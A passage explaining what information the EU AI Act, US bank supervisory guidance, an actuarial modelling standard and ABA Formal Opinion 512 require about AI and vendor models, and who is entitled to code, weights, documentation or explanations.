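The EU's AI Act has the widest disclosure duties of any law discussed here. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. These include software that scores people's creditworthiness, helps decide who gets public benefits or health services, or assists judges, as well as AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale. Software that a lawyer uses to draft a contract is generally not high-risk, because the category for justice covers courts and similar bodies.

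The Act entitles different people to different information:

| Who receives it | What they receive | Code or weights? |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital, bank or agency that uses a high-risk system | Instructions that cover its purpose, accuracy, known risks, input data and human oversight, and how to interpret its output | No |
| The national authority that polices the market | Technical documentation and the data used for training and testing | Source code, under conditions |
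| The body that assesses some systems before sale | The same documentation and data | The trained model and its relevant parameters, under conditions |
| A company that builds a product on a general-purpose model | The model's abilities and limits, its design, and a description of its training data | No |
| The European Commission's AI Office | Technical documentation of a general-purpose model, on request | The Commission can demand access to the model, including source code, for an evaluation |
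| The public | A summary of the content used to train a general-purpose model | No |

A national authority can see a high-risk system's source code only if it needs the code to assess whether the system complies with the Act, and has already tried testing the system and reading its documentation or found these insufficient. A similar rule covers the assessment body's access to the trained model. Both the authority and the assessment body must keep what they see confidential.

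This order of steps can leave faults undetected when tests seldom reveal them. If an authority tests a program like FST, New York's DNA software, and gets plausible results, it may never conclude that it needs the code.

The developer must state in the technical documentation what the system was designed to optimise. That statement would have shown that the American care-programme model ranked patients by their future cost instead of their illness. But this documentation goes to the authorities. The instructions for hospitals must explain the system's purpose and help staff interpret its output. They ought to include what the system predicts, but this is not explicit in the Act, so a hospital would do well to ask.

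The Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. The organisation that uses a system must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. A patient may complain a year later, so a hospital that wants to reconstruct old decisions should keep its logs longer.

Separate rules apply to general-purpose models such as GPT and Llama. Their developers must write technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A lawyer who uses a product built on such a model has no right to the information the product's maker received, and depends on the maker to pass it on.

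Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, and publish its weights, design and instructions for use, don't have to prepare the first two of these, but they still need the copyright policy and the public summary. The exemption doesn't apply to the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, it also excludes models whose licences restrict who may use them or for what, so many open-weight models don't qualify.

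This exemption is based on the assumption that published weights can replace documentation, but a hospital could not use the weights and the public summary of the main training data sources to find out which patients are missing from the data. A vendor that builds a high-risk product on an open model gets no exemption for the product and must document the whole system, even if the model's developer told it very little.

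A person has a right to an explanation if an organisation relies on a listed high-risk system to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she thinks the decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Unlike the European data-protection right in the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* case, this right applies even if the decision was not fully automated, for example when a loan officer signs off on a score.

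The organisation that made the decision must give the explanation, and the Act does not entitle the person to the vendor's code. A bank that knows its model only from the instructions can explain only as much as they allow. The right does not cover AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a product such as a medical device, so a patient could not use the right to question most diagnostic software.

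Much of this is not yet in force. The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that year and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The right to an explanation will probably have little effect before December 2027, because it depends on the postponed rules that define high-risk systems.

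### Banks

American bank supervisors expect a bank to manage the risk of every model it relies on, including a vendor's. In 2011 they issued guidance on how to do this, known as SR 11-7. They accepted that a vendor might not let a bank see its code, but expected the bank to ask how the vendor had designed and tested the model, what the model was for and where it should not be used. They also expected the bank to check the model on its own customers and to plan for the vendor ending its support.

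A bank that could not see the vendor's code was expected to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking, which don't require access to it. In sensitivity analysis, staff change one input, such as an applicant's income, and check whether the score moves in a sensible direction and by a sensible amount. In benchmarking, they compare the model's answers with those of another model.

In April 2026 US bank supervisors replaced SR 11-7, their guidance on model risk management, with shorter guidance that leaves more to each bank's judgement. Banks are still responsible for the vendor models they use. The new guidance does not cover generative AI, which is changing quickly, so a banker who uses a language model to summarise a company's accounts has less specific direction than one who uses a credit score. Neither version binds vendors, so a bank's influence over them comes from its power to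 refuse a model if the vendor won't answer its questions.

Consumer credit law puts more pressure on vendors, though indirectly. An American lender that refuses someone credit must give the specific main reasons, either automatically or on request. If the lender used a scoring system, those reasons must be factors the system actually scored. The law has no exception for models that are hard to explain, so a lender cannot safely buy a score that comes without reasons. The lender still has to trust that the reasons are accurate, which is hard to confirm for a complex model.

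### Actuaries

Actuaries estimate future costs for insurers and pension funds, often with models from specialist companies. Under the US standard on modelling, Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56, an actuary who relies on a model someone else developed should make a reasonable attempt to understand its original purpose, how it works in general, which inputs and assumptions affect it most, and its main strengths and limitations.

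If she can get little information about the model, or cannot understand how it works, the standard does not forbid her to use it, but she has to disclose how much she relied on it. A pension fund that receives her report then knows that part of it rests on a model she could not fully examine, and can ask for a second opinion or a wider margin of safety.

Few doctors tell patients anything comparable. The duty is easy to meet and needs no cooperation from the vendor, but the disclosure is useful only if the reader can act on it. A fund's trustees can commission another estimate, but a patient in an emergency ward can do very little after learning that nobody there understands the alarm. The disclosure may also become a standard paragraph that readers skip.

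### Lawyers

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024, says that lawyers who use generative AI need not become experts in the technology but must have a reasonable understanding of what the particular tool can and cannot do. They may get this by reading about the tool or by consulting someone who knows it. The opinion is advisory because each state sets its own rules for lawyers.

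Lawyers must also check the output, and how much checking they must do depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who asks for ideas can check less than one who files a brief. The opinion gives the example of a tool that summarises many contracts. A lawyer who has tested it on a smaller set, by reading those contracts and comparing them with the summaries, may not have to read every contract in the full set.

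This is effectively black-box testing, with the same limits. For example, if 30 summaries contain no mistakes, the true error rate could still be almost 10%.

The opinion's strictest requirements concern confidentiality. Before entering a client's information, a lawyer has to find out who will be able to see it and whether the tool will learn from it, either by reading the vendor's terms of use and privacy policy or by asking someone who understands them. If the tool learns from what users enter, she needs the client's informed consent, and a general clause in the engagement letter is not enough. These rules don't require the vendor to answer her questions. If it won't, she has to keep the client's information out of the tool or use another one.
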